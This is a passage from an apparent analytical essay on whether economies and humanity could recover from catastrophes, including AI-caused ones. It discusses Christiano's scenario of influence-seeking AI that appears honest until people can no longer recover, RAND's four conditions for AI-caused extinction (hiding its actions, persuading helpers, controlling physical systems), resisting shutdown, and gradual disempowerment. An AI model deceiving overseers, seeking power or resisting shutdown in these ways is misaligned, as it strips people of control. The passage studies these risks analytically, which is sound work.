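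Geography gives some protection. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which regions could best withstand various global catastrophes, found that geographic isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good government and decentralised systems help most often. No place is resilient to every kind of catastrophe. Australia does well across the widest range, but it would still need continued trade and international cooperation. A feature that protects a place from the immediate impact may also leave it worse off later.

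### A cause that acts against repair

Most economic models of disaster assume that a shock reduces output or capital once and then leaves people to rebuild. An earthquake fits this assumption because it ends before most of the repair begins. Aftershocks may follow, but they do not depend on what the builders do.

Suppose again that a shock puts output 20 per cent below its old path and repairs close a tenth of the remaining gap each year. Now suppose a continuing cause adds three percentage points of damage a year. In the last row of the table, the cause also halves the speed of repair, perhaps by disrupting transport or communications.

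| Type of damage | Output gap at first | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shock | 20% | 7% | 0.1% |
| Continuing damage | 20% | 27% | 30% |
| Continuing damage and slower repair | 20% | 36% | 57% |

The gap stops changing when yearly repairs equal yearly damage. Its size is then the yearly damage divided by the share of the gap that people repair each year. In the second row that is 3 divided by 0.1, or 30 per cent, and in the third it is 60 per cent. In both cases people rebuild every year without closing the gap.

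None of these gaps is permanent yet. If the cause in the second row disappeared after fifty years, the gap would fall from 30 per cent to less than 4 per cent over the next twenty years. The damage is therefore permanent only if the cause will not end on its own and people cannot end it.

Damage is harder to recover from when its cause reacts to what people do than when it simply continues. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term agency risk for a threat from someone or something that deliberately tries to reach everyone. Such an agent can anticipate survival plans and respond to them, which a flood or a virus cannot. Human enemies have always been able to do this, but past conquerors needed food, labour and taxes from the people they defeated, and they could lose the next war.

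Machines can already obstruct repair on a small scale, without hostile intent. *When AI agents misbehave* (Woods, 2025) presents findings from aviation that automated systems can counteract or overrule a crew's attempts to correct a worsening situation. They can also hide other automated systems' misbehaviour, or compensate for it until the aircraft is in an unusual state that makes recovery even harder for the crew. These failures end with the flight, so they are evidence that automation can obstruct repair, but not that it could do so indefinitely.

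Sienicki and Sienicki agree that switching an AI off works well when the model runs on known hardware. People have to notice the danger in time, find the equipment and stop it without causing something worse. Each step gets harder if many copies are running in different countries, or if hospitals and food distributors cannot function without them. An organisation with the legal right and the technical means to shut a system down may still not dare to do it.

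Also, if other people and systems have already acted on the machine's output, switching it off prevents further harm but does not reverse harm already under way. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat control as a property of the whole arrangement, including independent backups and people who still know how to work without the machine.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), described a more extreme case in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. He imagined people delegating their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems together would be powerful enough to stop people from reversing the change.

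### Correlated automation failure

Christiano's earlier *What failure looks like* (2019) described how such a situation could turn into a sudden catastrophe. Developers train AI systems by trying many variations and keeping those that perform well. Some variations may tend to increase their own influence, and these would also perform well in training, because good performance is a way to gain influence.

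Stricter selection may not remove AI systems that seek power. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem honest and helpful, then seeming honest and helpful becomes the best way to gain power. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. He thought one reason for hope was that training changes systems gradually, so developers might arrive at one that does roughly the right thing before any is sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending.

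At first, AI systems that seek influence would mostly be useful. Some would occasionally fail badly, and people would repair the damage. Meanwhile, companies, police forces and armies would come to rely on automation. Eventually, people could no longer recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together.

While people can still recover from a breakdown, an AI system that misbehaves risks losing whatever influence it has, so it does better by cooperating. Once people can no longer recover, the system may gain more by securing a strong position for what follows the breakdown.

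Christiano expected the catastrophe to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Society is weakest then, so recovery would first become impossible at such a time, and the crisis itself could start the breakdown. A few AI systems would fail because conditions were unlike those in their training. Their failures would make conditions even more unfamiliar, causing more systems to fail, and frightened people would make mistakes too.

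Correlated damage is harder to recover from because past recoveries relied heavily on help from undamaged places. If every region depends on similar AI systems and those systems all fail in the same month, no region can help the others.

If the machines merely broke, a simultaneous failure would be terrible but not permanent, because survivors with the right skills could restore services by hand or with older equipment. Christiano's catastrophe is unrecoverable because powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards, and people probably cannot get rid of them. The last two conditions in the test would then both fail.

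Christiano says little about why people could not remove the AI systems by force. A commenter on his essay argued that any effective army would by then consist of robots. The commenter also complained that the essay's gentle wording had led a journalist to picture machines that only gave people persuasive advice.

One weakness in Christiano's account is that AI systems built by rival companies might have conflicting aims, and some might help people against the others. Another is that governments could require manual backups and trained staff long before the dangerous point, though he thought that reducing dependence on fragile automation would take a large and possibly very expensive effort. He also wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely, so the essay is better evidence of a possible mechanism than of a particular future.

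According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), that year's International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents had recently acted autonomously and maliciously, in ways that resemble the feared behaviour.

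### Why people are hard to eliminate

Humans live on every continent, in very different climates, and some have little contact with the rest. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) explains that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all these environments and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. It would also have to defeat people's attempts to understand it and respond. Most of the threats the paper reviews could cause a global catastrophe but would probably not cause extinction on their own.

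RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his two colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They considered nuclear war, disease and climate change in turn.

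Researchers concluded that even a war using every nuclear weapon would probably leave enough survivors to continue the species. They could not rule out extinction through disease or through deliberate changes to the climate far more extreme than ordinary warming. But they found that causing extinction in any of these ways would be immensely difficult and could not happen by accident.

The size of the human population makes extinction hard to cause. Vermeer calculates that a cause that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But dispersal could also hinder recovery. If the deaths were spread evenly, a city of a million would have a hundred survivors and a town of ten thousand would have one. There could be enough survivors to continue the species, yet they might struggle to find one another, let alone run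 a power grid. Isolated communities that escaped altogether would be in a much better position.

The RAND team also listed four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction. It would need

- an objective that involved human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

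The attempt would fail without all four. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally. So the study found high barriers and did not confirm its original hypothesis outright. The Sociable, a technology news site, summarizes the report as concluding that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own.

An AI's need for maintenance may be the highest barrier to its causing human extinction. A post on the AI Impacts blog argues that an AI which killed the people who run power grids and make computer chips would destroy what keeps it running. It might learn to do their work, but it could not be confident that it had succeeded without testing the whole supply chain. This is a good argument against an early attempt at extinction. It is no argument against loss of control, though, because an AI could need human workers without leaving them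 in charge.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that RAND looked for ways an AI could kill everyone while people were still free to resist, hide and rebuild. If people had already lost control, the AI could take as long as it needed. Dispersal protects people well against a single event, but it would protect them poorly against an AI that stayed in control.

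I think this objection is right about what RAND left out, but it also needs an argument that AI systems could take control from billions of people and keep it. RAND's findings do not settle whether they could, because the team decided at the outset not to count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society. Their evidence therefore bears mainly on one of the three endpoints.

Another reason for caution, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, is that one catastrophe can trigger others or coincide with them. A nuclear war, for instance, would probably not kill everyone but would badly weaken people's ability to deal with a pandemic. Analysts who consider threats one at a time can miss these combined effects.

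Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to human extinction or something equally bad. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Vermeer doubts that such forecasts are useful for policy. Someone can accept RAND's account of the barriers and still agree with Hubinger if they expect AI to become capable enough to overcome them.

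### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide the defences against extinction into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from growing into a global one. Resilience allows some people to survive a global catastrophe and eventually rebuild. The chance of extinction from a given threat is

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*,

where *c* is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, *g* the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

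With invented values of 50, 20 and 5 per cent for the three factors, *p* is 0.5 per cent. Halving any factor halves *p*, but taking five percentage points off *c* lowers *p* only to 0.45 per cent, whereas taking five points off *e* lowers it to zero. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which factor people can halve most cheaply. As the easy improvements to one layer run out, another becomes the better investment, so a large enough budget should support all three.

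In one scenario they classify, an AI system rapidly improves and kills people to stop them from interfering. Prevention fails because nobody foresaw the danger. Response is difficult because the damage grows enormously in a single step, leaving few chances to intervene, although blocking that step would be very effective. Resilience is weak because the AI can anticipate where people will take refuge. The description of prevention has become outdated since 2020. AI companies' own staff now warn of extinction, so the danger would fit better under accidents, the category for harms that people foresee but do not intend.

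The layers can also fail together. Dung and Mai, who study combinations of AI safety techniques, stress that having several protections helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three layers fails a tenth of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a thousand cases. If half of each layer's failures come from one shared cause, such as a common dependence on the same AI model, all three fail together about once in twenty. The formula for *p* allows for this, because *g* and *e* are conditional on the earlier layers having failed. People who instead estimate each layer on its own and multiply the results will get a number that is far too low.

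One catastrophe can also remove the protection against the next. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two aircraft on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many flights there that aircraft could not use the taxi route that normally kept them off the runway. The researchers also advise keeping contingency plans for a power cut somewhere other than a computer.

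Stockpiles, shelters and local food supplies work best against threats that pass, including many possible AI incidents. A cyberattack, an accidental war or a widespread software failure might do terrible damage and then stop, and people who had prepared could rebuild. Against an AI system that continued to hunt for survivors or govern them, a shelter would mostly delay the harm, and *e* might be close to 1 whatever people had stored. Most protection would then have to come from prevention and early response, while people could still switch the system off.

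## Could output recover while people do not?

Studies of past disasters mostly measure recovery by output, consumption or city size. Output was a reasonable guide to how people were doing because people were needed to produce it. Japan's factories could not have returned to their old level of production after 1945 if nobody had been left to work in them. But if machines could do all the work, output could recover from a catastrophe, or keep growing during it, while people did not recover at all.

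### Production with and without workers

Leaving out productivity, the production function behind the Solow model is

*Y* = *K*^α × *L*^(1−α),

where α is capital's share. Capital and labour multiply each other, so output is zero without workers, however many machines remain.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task people can. They divide work into small tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them. People can do all the tasks, and machines can do those below a threshold that rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one holds back the rest. Once machines can do everything, capital can replace labour anywhere, and output becomes

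*Y* = *A* × (*K* + *L*).

Capital and labour now add. With no workers, *Y* = *AK*, and output grows as fast as the stock of machines.

Suppose an economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour, and a disaster kills workers but leaves the machines intact. The table shows output after the disaster as a percentage of its level before. α is one third in the first column of results, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 in the middle one.

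| Workers killed | Labour essential | 99 per cent of tasks automated | All tasks automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 63% | 95% | 95% |
| 99 per cent | 5% | 84% | 91% |
| 99.99 per cent | 0.2% | 8% | 91% |
| All | 0% | 0% | 91% |

An economy can run without people only if every task is automated. Automating 99 per cent of tasks protects output against the loss of nearly all workers, but output still falls to zero if nobody is left to do the remaining 1 per cent.

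In the right-hand column, output falls by 9 per cent when everyone dies. If the machines then added 4 per cent a year to the capital stock, output would pass its old level in under three years. An economist looking only at output would record a partial recovery. Output per person can mislead even more, since output per surviving worker rises by 91 per cent when half the workers die in the fully automated economy.

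In the model, a household decides how much to save. For output to recover without one, an AI system or automated company would have to keep ordering new machines for purposes of its own. Economists could reasonably refuse to call that output income, since nobody would receive it.

### What full automation would have to include

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar formula in a different way. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and shows that machines eventually do all such work if AGI arrives and computing power grows without limit. He writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that "in the AGI world, we would not be missed". People may still earn wages from work that is not a bottleneck, though labour's share of income falls towards zero.

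He lists producing energy and maintaining infrastructure among the likely bottlenecks, and assumes computers can control whatever machinery this physical work requires. For an economy to outlast its people, machines would have to repair power lines, mine and refine metals, build chip factories and replace the robots that do this work.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) treats physical work separately. Moravec's paradox is that some things people find easy, such as walking over rough ground, are hard for machines. If machines can never do the physical tasks, or if computing power stops growing, labour keeps a positive share of income permanently. In one worked example, where computing power grows by 22 per cent a year, labour's share settles near half once machines have taken over cognitive work, and reaches zero only by year 100. If computing power doubled every year instead,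 the same total growth would take about 29 years.

Restrepo's own figures suggest that losing people today would still greatly reduce output. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. Even at the lower figure for the brain, computing capacity would have to grow about 80,000-fold to match eight billion people. This comparison is rough because raw operations are a crude measure of useful work.

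Growth without people could also run into physical limits. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, to their model, growth can slow and eventually stop.

### Losing influence while output grows

People could lose their economic importance without dying. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this alone could lead people to lose control over their future. Institutions serve people partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because no society has yet had institutions that could function without people.

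In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour, and about 70 per cent is consumer spending. Businesses make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because someone needs their work. If companies replace workers with AI, less of the economy's income reaches households, and businesses have less reason to produce for them.

Governments depend on people too. They need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have had reasons to educate their citizens and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI profits to a rentier state, which gets its income from sources such as oil and so depends less on its citizens. If the government also automates its police and army, it no longer has to worry about officers and soldiers refusing orders.

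This can happen without any one incident triggering it. A company adopts AI because its competitors do, and a government does so because its rivals might gain a military advantage. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people may compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against autonomous systems. If these teams win business while producing work that departs from human values, important work could drift from what people want even though people are still involved in it.

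Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of resources and make fewer of the decisions that matter. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. GDP could grow quickly in both cases, so an economist would find no shock from which to measure recovery.

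A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then rely on a government that no longer needed them. This is a serious problem, though it does not show that governments would abuse their position. Norway was already a democracy when it became rich from oil, and it has remained one. But it still taxes its citizens heavily, so it is only a partial test of what happens when a government does not need its citizens.

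The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out negative feedback. These scenarios describe societies sliding towards catastrophe with little organised opposition, although technological change has often provoked conflict and people have sometimes changed its direction. The criticism is somewhat too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues consider whether governments could restrain markets and whether citizens could coordinate. But they say more about the pressures to adopt AI than about the resistance it might provoke.

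A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers, and a tax revolt hurts a government that needs the revenue. People therefore have the most bargaining power early on, while their work and taxes are still needed. But at that point they have lost little and may see no reason to use it.

### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that may never involve a collapse. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, examines how smaller harms could build up to a collapse. In the usual picture of AI catastrophe, which Kasirzadeh calls decisive, a single superintelligent system gains access to almost everything, and the damage accelerates largely unchecked. In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems cause local disruptions, which spread through groups of connected institutions and amplify one another. Each disruption leaves society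 less able to cope with the next, until an event that it could once have survived causes an unrecoverable collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake news has destroyed trust, surveillance has weakened democracy, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too divided and distrusted to respond together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

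Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh argues that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. Countries recovered from the pandemic even though it had reached almost all of them. The accumulative account still needs a reason why survivors could not restore power, trade and government over the following decades.

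An accumulative catastrophe would at least show clearly in output, which would fall sharply when the collapse came. Gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control, could leave output untouched, so statistics that work well for detecting an accumulative catastrophe could miss it.

### Why removing AI might not restore lost skills

A metal ruler springs back if you bend it a little, but stays bent if you bend it too far. The bent ruler is an example of hysteresis, in which removing a cause does not undo its effect. Several models published in 2026 apply the idea to skills that people lose by relying on AI.

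*Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu 2026) models people's ability to handle unfamiliar problems. People build this ability by exploring, which includes diagnosing faults, testing ideas and revising them. They lose it when their work becomes routine. The ability grows faster when people already have more of it, because learners need mentors and experienced colleagues, but growth slows as the ability approaches its maximum.

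In Battu's main example, with capacity *z* and exploration *s* both between 0 and 1, the rate of change of capacity is

4 × *s* × *z*² × (1 − *z*) − (1 − *s*) × *z*.

The first part represents what people build, and the second represents what they lose. Exploration is 0.85 without AI and falls by 0.06 for each 0.1 increase in AI assistance. The table shows the consequences.

| AI assistance | Exploration | Capacity people can sustain | Capacity below which they keep losing it |
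|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.583 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.49 | none | any level |

Once AI assistance passes about 0.583, no positive level of capacity is sustainable, and capacity declines towards zero. If people notice when capacity has fallen to 0.20, they would have to cut AI assistance below about 0.40 to reverse the decline, even though 0.50 would have been sustainable before it began. If capacity had fallen below 0.05, even giving up AI completely would not be enough, and they would have to rebuild capacity directly through training and apprenticeships.

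With these numbers, people could lose most of their capacity and still recover it by giving up AI. Battu chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data. The result also depends on AI replacing exploration. An assistant that asked users for their own diagnosis first, or helped them test competing ideas, could increase their capacity.

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) draws more on data. In its model, people gain skill through practice and forget it when they delegate work to AI. They delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others delegate too. In simulations, human capability collapses when AI reaches about 85 per cent of expert ability. On a scale from 0 to 1, capability stays above 0.80 while AI is below 80 per cent of expert ability, but drops to 0.16 when AI reaches 90 per cent.

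The evidence that people lose skills is real but mostly short-term:

- Students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower than others in exams without it.
- Experienced endoscopists detected 21 per cent fewer adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, when they lost AI assistance after 12 weeks.
- In a study of airline pilots used to automation, 38 per cent failed basic tests of situational awareness.

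Park and colleagues fitted a separate forgetting rate to each of these results. Because each rate was fitted to a single measured decline, the equation was bound to fit. They also fitted the model to mathematics scores in 15 countries, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, but acknowledge that this cannot establish cause. They say the evidence supports the rates at which skills decay, but not the model's predictions of a threshold and two stable states.

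The predictions can be tested. On the chosen benchmarks, GPT-4 averaged 86 per cent of expert performance in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 averaged 96 per cent in April 2025. If the proposed threshold is correct, workers who rely heavily on such systems should already have begun to lose skills, and should regain them much more slowly than they lost them.

In the model, people who depend fully on AI could still eventually recover their skill if they stopped delegating, because the equation allows them to relearn slowly from almost nothing. The practical danger is that they might need the skill sooner, for example to keep hospitals and power stations running while they switched off a dangerous AI system.

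### Could people keep control?

People could own the machines that replaced them. Restrepo suggests sharing the income from computing through a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource like land. He also argues that total wages need not fall below their pre-AGI level. A group of workers could always withdraw and produce as they did before, so employers in a competitive economy must pay them at least as much. But this argument fails if the workers need land or energy that the AI economy also uses. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse under full automation.

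Ownership may not preserve power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began and lost influence to entrepreneurs. But they lost it to other people, under a legal system that still protected their property. The example supports the claim that owners can lose relative influence more than the claim that they would end up destitute or helpless.

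Voters could also reserve some decisions for people. Korinek and Suh show that if society reserves enough jobs for humans, including those of judges and priests, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. Human judges and lawmakers would also preserve a legal way to reverse other decisions. But reserving jobs reduces output, and countries that do it may fall behind others. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to be mainly stopgaps unless countries coordinate.

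Dependence is easiest to reverse while people keep alternatives in working order. In Park and colleagues' simulations with AI at 90 per cent of expert ability, doing a fifth of all tasks without AI nearly doubled people's capability, from 0.16 to 0.31. Reaching 0.5, the level Park and colleagues treat as resilient, required doing 40 per cent of tasks without AI. These figures come from a model, but the US aviation regulator already follows the same principle in recommending that pilots do more manual flying.

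### What would have to recover

For people to have recovered from a catastrophe or a long decline, at least four things would have to recover besides total output:

- **Population:** there are enough people to sustain their numbers.
- **Living standards:** people themselves receive enough food, housing, energy and care, however much the machines produce.
- **Independent ability:** people can do essential work without the AI systems they may need to switch off, or can learn to do it in time.
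- **Effective power:** people can change laws, replace leaders and overrule or remove AI systems.

Population and living standards are fairly easy to measure. Independent ability is harder, because a loss of skill may stay hidden until the AI stops working. Effective power may be the hardest to judge, since people can keep their formal authority after losing any real influence, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out.

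## Can an economic model contain an outcome with no recovery?

Output can keep growing after the people it served have gone, so a model that tracks only output could miss an extinction entirely. Economists who compare possible futures usually try to measure people's welfare instead. The formula in Leigh's lecture, which the Australian Treasury published, also records whether humanity has survived:

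*W* = E ∫ e^(−ρ*t*) *u*(*c_t*) *S_t* *dt*

- *c_t* is consumption at time *t*, the goods and services that people use.
- *u* converts consumption into welfare, which economists call utility. It rises more slowly as people grow richer, because an extra meal matters more to someone who is hungry.
- e^(−ρ*t*) is the weight on welfare at time *t*. The discount rate, ρ, is the yearly rate at which this weight shrinks. At 2 per cent, welfare 35 years from now counts half as much as welfare today.
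- *S_t* is the survival term, which equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards.
- ∫ adds up welfare from today into the infinite future, and E averages the total over all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.

In an ordinary disaster, *c_t* falls and then recovers while *S_t* stays at 1, whereas in an extinction *S_t* falls to 0 and stays there. A model that omits *S_t* is equivalent to one in which *S_t* is always 1.

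The other two endpoints are harder to model. If people survive but can never rebuild, a modeller can keep *S_t* at 1 and hold consumption very low. Permanent loss of control is more difficult, because people might be rich under AI systems they could never remove, and a formula based on consumption would then show no loss. A modeller could set *S_t* to 0 in that case too, or make welfare depend on self-government as well as consumption. Either choice is mathematically possible, but the modeller has to decide how bad the outcome is.

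### Three losses compared

If people's welfare would stay at 1 a year for ever without a shock, the total discounted loss from a shock is the initial loss divided by the sum of the discount rate and the rate at which the loss fades. With an initial loss of 20 per cent of welfare that fades at 10 per cent a year, and a 2 per cent discount rate, the total is 0.2 / (0.02 + 0.10), or about 1.7 years' worth of welfare.

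| Event | Cost at a 2 per cent discount rate | Cost at a 5 per cent discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent loss, fading at 10 per cent a year | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Permanent 20 per cent loss | 10 | 4 |
| Extinction | 50 | 20 |

The discount rate hardly affects the cost of the temporary shock, because most of that cost comes early, but it greatly affects the cost of extinction. At a discount rate of 0.1 per cent, the temporary shock would cost 2 and extinction would cost 1,000. Economists who study only recoverable shocks can therefore use different discount rates and still get similar results.

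The loss from extinction is exactly five times the permanent 20 per cent loss at either rate, so in this formula extinction is just a permanent loss of everything. Leigh is right that extinction differs in structure from a shock that fades, but economic scars are partly similar because they can also last. People who are 20 per cent poorer might still catch up, and they don't here only because the example assumes they won't.

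### An idea from resource economics

Economists modelled catastrophes without recovery long before they worried about AI. Cropper (1976) compared a temporary catastrophe with an irreversible one in *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*. In the temporary case, using nuclear power adds to a stock of radioactive waste. Welfare falls to zero if the stock passes a critical level, which varies unpredictably. But welfare can recover, because the waste decays and people can pay to clean it up.

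In the irreversible case, society lives off a resource of unknown size that has no substitute. When the resource runs out, welfare is zero forever, which Cropper called "tantamount to truncating the planning horizon".

The two cases have nearly the same mathematics. Cropper multiplies welfare by the chance that catastrophe has not struck, which depends on the amount of waste in one case and on the amount of the resource used so far in the other. That chance can rise again in the first case because waste can shrink, but it can only fall in the second because the total used can only grow.

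### Why a constant danger resembles impatience

The simplest way to put extinction into the welfare formula is to give it a constant hazard rate, *h*. The chance that humanity survives to time *t* is then e^(−*ht*), and this is also the average value of *S_t*. Multiplying it by the discount factor gives

e^(−ρ*t*) × e^(−*ht*) = e^(−(ρ + *h*)*t*).

The hazard rate adds to the discount rate. With a discount rate of 2 per cent and a hazard of 0.2 per cent a year, the future is worth 1 / 0.022, or 45.5, instead of the 50 it would be worth without the hazard. A planner who faced no hazard but discounted at 2.2 per cent would assign each plan the same value as a planner who faced the hazard and discounted at 2 per cent.

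Tsur and Zemel (2002), in *Endangered aquifers*, worked out an odd consequence of this for coastal groundwater. Pumping too much can let in seawater. Sometimes people can pay to clean up the aquifer and keep using it, and sometimes the damage makes it worthless for ever. The table shows how a manager should respond, compared with one who faces no such danger.

| What lets the seawater in | If people can repair the damage | If nobody can repair it |
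|---|---|---|
| The water falls to a level the manager knows | Stay above that level | Stay above that level |
| The water falls to a fixed level the manager does not know | Pump less | Pump less |
| Chance events, more likely when the water is low | Pump less | Could go either way |
| Chance events, equally likely at any level | No change | Pump more |

In the bottom right-hand case, the manager cannot influence the danger and will lose everything when it strikes, so it makes sense to use the water while it lasts. By the same logic, a society facing a constant risk of extinction from AI should save less for the future, but only if nothing it does affects that risk. If it could halve the hazard to 0.1 per cent, the value of the future would rise from 45.5 to 47.6, a gain of about two years' welfare.

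The second row describes a danger that people can avoid by stopping in time. A manager who stops may never learn whether continuing was safe, while one who continues finds the limit by crossing it. Tsur and Zemel observe that changing the policy can no longer help after that. A modeller who includes an irreversible event therefore has to account for the loss in advance. Tsur and Zemel (2021), in *Resource Management*, review many later models and find that the trigger, the form of the damage and what happens afterwards all strongly affect the best response.

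### Disasters that leave a consumer alive

Macroeconomists more often use rare-disaster models in the tradition of Barro, in which there is a small chance each year that a war or depression will reduce consumption by some fraction. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, cites a study by Nakamura and colleagues, which found that a country had a 1.7 per cent chance each year of entering a disaster and that the average disaster lasted 6.5 years.

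If each such disaster permanently removed 30 per cent of welfare, roughly the average fall in consumption at the worst point, the total loss would be about 10 on the scale of the earlier example with a 2 per cent discount rate. The loss from a 0.2 per cent yearly hazard of extinction is about 4.5. The disasters cause a larger loss because they are much more frequent than extinction.

But however many disasters strike, some consumption always remains. After ten of these permanent losses in a row, consumption would be 2.8 per cent of its original level, and the model would still contain its representative consumer, an imaginary individual who stands for the whole population. If a disaster killed half the population and left the survivors' consumption unchanged, the representative consumer's consumption would not change either.

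Economists developed these models largely to explain why shares pay higher returns than safe bonds, and that explanation requires a living investor. Leigh cites work by Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck that goes further, showing that disasters can cost far more than the expected loss of consumption suggests, especially when the calculation also includes the value of lost lives.

### Why extinction is not zero consumption

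It might seem easy to turn a rare disaster into extinction by cutting consumption by 100 per cent. With the most common utility functions, this does not work. Economists often write

*u*(*c*) = *c*^(1−θ) / (1 − θ),

where θ is risk aversion, which sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. When θ equals 1, they use the logarithm of consumption instead.

| Consumption | Utility when θ = 0.5 | Utility when θ = 1 | Utility when θ = 2 |
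|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | −2.3 | −10 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | −4.6 | −100 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | −9.2 | −10,000 |
| 0 | 0 | no lower limit | no lower limit |

If θ is 1 or more, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Any chance of zero consumption then makes expected welfare infinitely bad. Nordhaus gives the example of an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. A society that followed this formula would pay even if the chance of a collision were one in a hundred billion billion.

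The formula describes a living person with nothing to consume, whereas extinction leaves nobody in that position. Cropper avoids the problem by assuming that zero consumption gives zero utility. A survival term also avoids it, but only if the modeller chooses the zero point of utility carefully. When θ is 2, every number in the right-hand column is negative, so replacing them with 0 after extinction would make extinction look like an improvement.

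The solution is to add a constant, so that a life worth living has positive utility. For θ = 2, the formula becomes

*u*(*c*) = 1/*D* − 1/*c*,

where *D* is a level of consumption so low that life is worth no more than death. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, uses this form and estimates *D* from the value of a statistical life. That is the sum implied by what people pay for small cuts in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If the value is about 100 times a person's yearly consumption, *D* is about 1 per cent of present consumption. If it is 1,000 times yearly consumption, *D* is about 0.1 per cent.

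### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change, put the chance that the world would eventually warm by more than 10°C at very roughly 5 per cent, and the chance of more than 20°C at 1 per cent. His "dismal theorem" concerns what happens to a cost-benefit analysis when nobody can rule out such extreme outcomes.

1. There are two dates, today and about two centuries from now. Consumption today is 1, and future consumption is uncertain.
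2. Weitzman asks how much people today should give up to provide one extra unit of consumption in the future. He weights each possible future by its probability and by how badly people there would need the extra unit. If θ is 2, people with a hundredth of today's consumption would need it 10,000 times as much as people do now.
3. Suppose the growth of consumption follows a bell curve of known width. Very bad futures then become unlikely faster than the need in them grows, so the answer is finite.
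4. In reality nobody knows the width of the curve. People have to estimate it from limited data, which contain few disasters or none. Averaging over all the widths that the data allow produces a curve with fatter tails, meaning that extreme outcomes are more likely.
5. In these fat tails, need eventually grows faster than probability shrinks. Adding up ever worse futures therefore gives a total with no upper limit.

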